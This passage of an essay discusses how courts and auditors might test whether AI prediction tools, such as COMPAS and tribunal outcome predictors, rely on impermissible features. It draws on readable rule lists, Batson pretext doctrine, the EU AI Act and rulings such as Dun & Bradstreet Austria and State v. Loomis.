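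An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about which features the model uses. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The simple model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that correlate with race.

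Her alternative is a short list of rules. In data from Broward County, Florida, the following list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
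4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

No expert wrote this list. A program searched for the one that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

Short lists also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, the chance of at least one error on the form is 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge can also see what a readable model leaves out. The seriousness of the current crime is not an input to COMPAS, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

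She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The rule list shows both the appeal and the limits of Rudin's position. Anyone can see that the first rule treats men and women differently, so people can debate whether it should without first running a substitution test. But reading the list does not settle that debate, and the rules can still rely on proxies for race, since age and criminal history correlate with race in the data sets she describes.

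The best reply is that her evidence comes mostly from data already arranged in meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. Court files are text, and marking the relevant factors by hand is slow. If a language model marks them instead, the prediction still relies partly on a black box, at an earlier step.

A readable model of text is not necessarily less accurate than an opaque one. In the Employment Tribunal study by Watson and colleagues, a readable list of weighted phrases predicted outcomes better than DeepSeek. But although the experts who checked the phrases could see what the model used, they sometimes disagreed about whether it should use them.

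### A justification that survives challenge

Some legal thinkers think the cause of a decision is the wrong thing to examine. In 1929 the American federal judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted that he often decided by hunch and looked for the legal reasons afterwards. The legal philosophers Richard Wasserstrom and Neil MacCormick later separated how a judge arrives at a decision from how she justifies it. Mathematicians judge a theorem by its proof, even if the person who discovered it first saw it in a dream. Likewise, if Kowal's judge applies the right law to findings that the evidence supports, and an appeal court finds no error, Kowal has received what she was legally entitled to, and it doesn't matter legally where the judge's first inclination came from.

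This position has practical advantages for AI. Nobody needs access to a model's internals or a company's trade secrets, because the parties can check the written argument themselves. It also avoids holding software to a standard that human judges don't meet.

The comparison with mathematics fails in close cases, because a competent judgment, unlike a proof, does not rule out the opposite conclusion. Public justification is therefore a weak test when the judge has a choice, although it is a demanding one when the law determines the answer.

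The significance of surviving a challenge also depends on who can bring one and what they can contest. In Britain, a worker who loses an unfair dismissal claim can appeal only on a point of law. Each appeal also concerns one decision, so it would not reveal a pattern across many.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, argue that whether an explanation of a court's software must be faithful or only plausible depends on why litigants should be able to challenge the software. If the purpose is to catch wrong results, an argument that played no part in producing the result can still be useful, because the other side can find its weak points. If the purpose is to respect the litigant, it matters more whether the stated reason was the real one.

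### A decision on permitted grounds

Suppose Kowal filed her claim a year late with no excuse, so she ought to lose. The software recommends rejecting the claim because of her Polish surname, and the judge accepts the recommendation. Kowal would have lost anyway, but she still seems to have grounds for complaint. The software counted her origin against her, and she could not contest this because nobody told her.

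Metikoš and van Domselaar describe two theories of procedural justice in which the chance to contest a decision has value in itself, even if it makes no difference to the result. In the dignitarian theory, a fair procedure respects litigants as rational agents who can understand reasons and reply to them. The relational theory views litigants as social beings whose relationships with others matter to their dignity. Metikoš and van Domselaar think the relational theory may protect litigants best, because it directs attention to whether a right to an explanation works in practice. They also quote the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call contesting a decision without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor".

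Of the four positions, only this one always requires a faithful explanation. If the surname produced the recommendation, a well-written paragraph about filing dates would lead Kowal to argue against the wrong reason.

The hardest objection is that excluding impermissible cues can lead to more errors. Suppose one predictor uses only permitted facts and gets 900 claims in 10,000 wrong, while another also uses impermissible cues and gets 700 wrong. Choosing the first gives the wrong result to 200 more people, whose dignity also matters. A second objection is that software feels no contempt for anyone, so its use of a surname cannot insult Kowal as a prejudiced judge would.

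The complaint doesn't depend on contempt, however, because the tribunal chose to act on the score, and Kowal's origin counted against her. The objection about the 200 people is harder to answer. It matters who they are, because the second predictor might make fewer mistakes overall but more about Polish claimants. If it makes fewer mistakes for every group, someone who still prefers the first predictor has to say how many more wrong results they would accept to have cases decided on proper grounds.

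The answer may depend on the cue. If the predictor relies on the judge's name, Kowal's result depends partly on luck, whereas if it relies on her surname, her origin becomes a reason for her losing. A judge is not allowed to give either as a reason, but the argument from respect is much stronger against using her surname.

### How law tests human reasons

Courts often have to decide whether someone's stated reasons were the real ones, and they can't see inside anyone's head.

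One method is to make decision-makers write down their reasons. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives litigants the right to a reasoned judgment and to see the relevant documents the court holds. English law also requires Kowal's tribunal to give reasons. The Court of Appeal held in *Meek v City of Birmingham District Council* (1987) that the parties are entitled to know why they won or lost. A judge who has to explain in writing why she disbelieved Kowal may find that she has no good reason and change her mind.

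Courts also compare like cases. Under British equality law, a tribunal asks whether an employer treated a worker worse than it treated, or would have treated, someone in materially the same position without the protected trait. Often no such person exists, so the tribunal has to imagine one. If the worker proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to show that there was none.

American courts developed a test for false reasons, or pretext, in disputes over jury selection. Lawyers there can remove some potential jurors without saying why. At James Batson's trial for burglary in Kentucky, the prosecutor removed all four Black people on the panel, and an all-white jury convicted him. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court set out three steps:

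1. The defendant points to facts suggesting that the prosecutor removed jurors because of their race.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason unrelated to race.
3. The trial judge decides whether the prosecutor discriminated on purpose.

The second step of a *Batson* challenge, in which the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason for striking a juror, is easy to pass. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in his *Batson* concurrence that any prosecutor could produce such a reason. In 1995, in *Purkett v. Elem*, the Supreme Court held that the reason need not be persuasive or even plausible at that step, and accepted a juror's long hair and beard as a neutral reason.

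The third step therefore decides most disputes, and later cases show what evidence can count. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the prosecutors' reasons for removing Black jurors applied equally to white jurors they had kept. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the prosecution's notes marked Black jurors' names with a "B". In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), over six trials of the same man, the state had removed 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors it could have removed. Before the sixth trial, prosecutors asked a total of 145 questions to the five Black people they removed and a total of 12 to the eleven white people who served.

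No single item on this list shows what a prosecutor was thinking. Together they can make the innocent explanation too hard to believe.

### Which of these tests carry over to a model?

Comparing like cases is the method that carries over best to models. It works better on them than on people because an auditor can run a substitution test, while a tribunal has to imagine how an employer would have treated an otherwise identical worker called Cole.

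A duty to give reasons does little to constrain a language model. It constrains judges partly because they find it uncomfortable to write a bad argument, and because colleagues and lawyers will expect the same reasoning in the next case. A language model can produce a lawful reason for either result in seconds, and that reason may have had little to do with how it reached its answer. An auditor can still test the stated reasons. If a model writes that the lack of a meeting decided Kowal's case, the auditor can add a meeting to the facts and check whether the answer changes.

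The *Batson* steps need one important change when applied to a predictor. In a jury dispute, the trial judge asks whether the prosecutor discriminated on purpose. Nearly every model would pass that test, because a developer can create one that penalises Polish surnames without anyone intending it. The auditor should instead ask whether the surname changed the output.

Moving the burden of proof makes even more sense for software than for people. Kowal might show that claimants with Polish surnames get lower scores than others with similar claims, but she can't inspect the model as the developer can, so the developer should have to show that permitted facts account for the difference. A developer who has kept the model can also run the test again, whereas a prosecutor can plausibly say he has forgotten why he removed a juror ten years ago.

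The developer's files could provide the same kind of evidence as the notes in *Foster*. They might show that someone chose an input knowing it was a proxy for nationality, or saw a worrying test result and released the model anyway. A trial judge also watches a prosecutor's face and manner while he gives his reasons, but a model provides no equivalent evidence.

### What current law requires

None of the best-known rules on AI in court and similar decisions requires testing which features a model used. One ruling by the EU's highest court comes close to requiring this, but only for a narrow group of decisions.

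The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Kowal's tribunal is outside the EU, so suppose that she had worked in Dublin. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give, as one example of a high-risk system, a tool that finds similar past cases and suggests text for the new decision based on how those cases ended. A simple search engine for case law is not high-risk, and neither is a tool for the parties and their lawyers. The same predictor, with the same shortcuts, could therefore be high-risk when the judge uses it and exempt from these duties when Kowal's lawyer does.

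Metikoš and van Domselaar describe ADELE, a pilot that helps judges in Italy and Bulgaria analyse case law and can predict outcomes. It gives users a general description of how it works, but cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction. It would probably be high-risk by the logic of the draft guidelines.

Lawmakers changed the timetable in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now sets the dates for court systems.

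| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification rules and main duties for high-risk systems in courts and other listed areas |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems that were already in use |

From December 2027, developers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. This should lead some developers to test whether their systems rely on nationality or sex, but the duty does not clearly cover the judge's name or phrases that reveal the result. The European Union's amendments also let developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they need it to find bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems, which would include courts,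 get the same permission but no obligation to look for bias.

The Act also gives a person the right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal effects and, in her view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights (current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page). The court would have to explain what part the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but the wording doesn't require it to say what the system's output depended on. It could apparently comply by telling Kowal that software had recommended rejecting her claim and that the judge rejected it because she filed late.

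It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendments left the general starting date unchanged, and Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so the article appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

**Dun & Bradstreet Austria.** An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

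The explanation has to cover the procedure and principles actually applied, so a merely plausible account would not satisfy the court. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a substitution test measures. The firm had also reported a different rating to her from the one it actually produced, and according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, it has to explain the difference.

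The ruling interprets the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that this right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it would apply to a "robot judge" but not to software that advises a human judge. That distinction may be less firm than it seems, because the same court's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a tribunal that almost always followed its predictor, though this remains untested.

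Even where the right applies, it concerns the person's own data, and the judge's name and the wording of a summary are not obviously data about Kowal. The firm also describes its own system, and the ruling does not require anyone else to check whether the description is true.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the defendant's COMPAS scores. Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting, objected that he could not challenge how the scores weighed the factors because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Wisconsin courts may use such scores as long as they are not decisive. Reports that contain them must carry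 written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders unfairly.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that this made the tool more accurate and served no discriminatory purpose, and that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. This reasoning is close to the first of the four positions, applied to a trait that judges should ignore under the Bangalore Principles. A judge who reads the warnings learns of the secrecy but gets no evidence about which features produced the defendant's score.

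**France's ban on profiling judges.** In 2019, France banned the use of judges' and court clerks' identity data to analyse, compare or predict their work, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The law doesn't require evidence that a model ignores those identities, and it may make detecting a model that infers who the judge is from other details harder. An auditor might swap judges' names or check whether a model scores one judge's cases differently from another's. Both use judges' identities to compare them, so the ban's wording could cover these tests.
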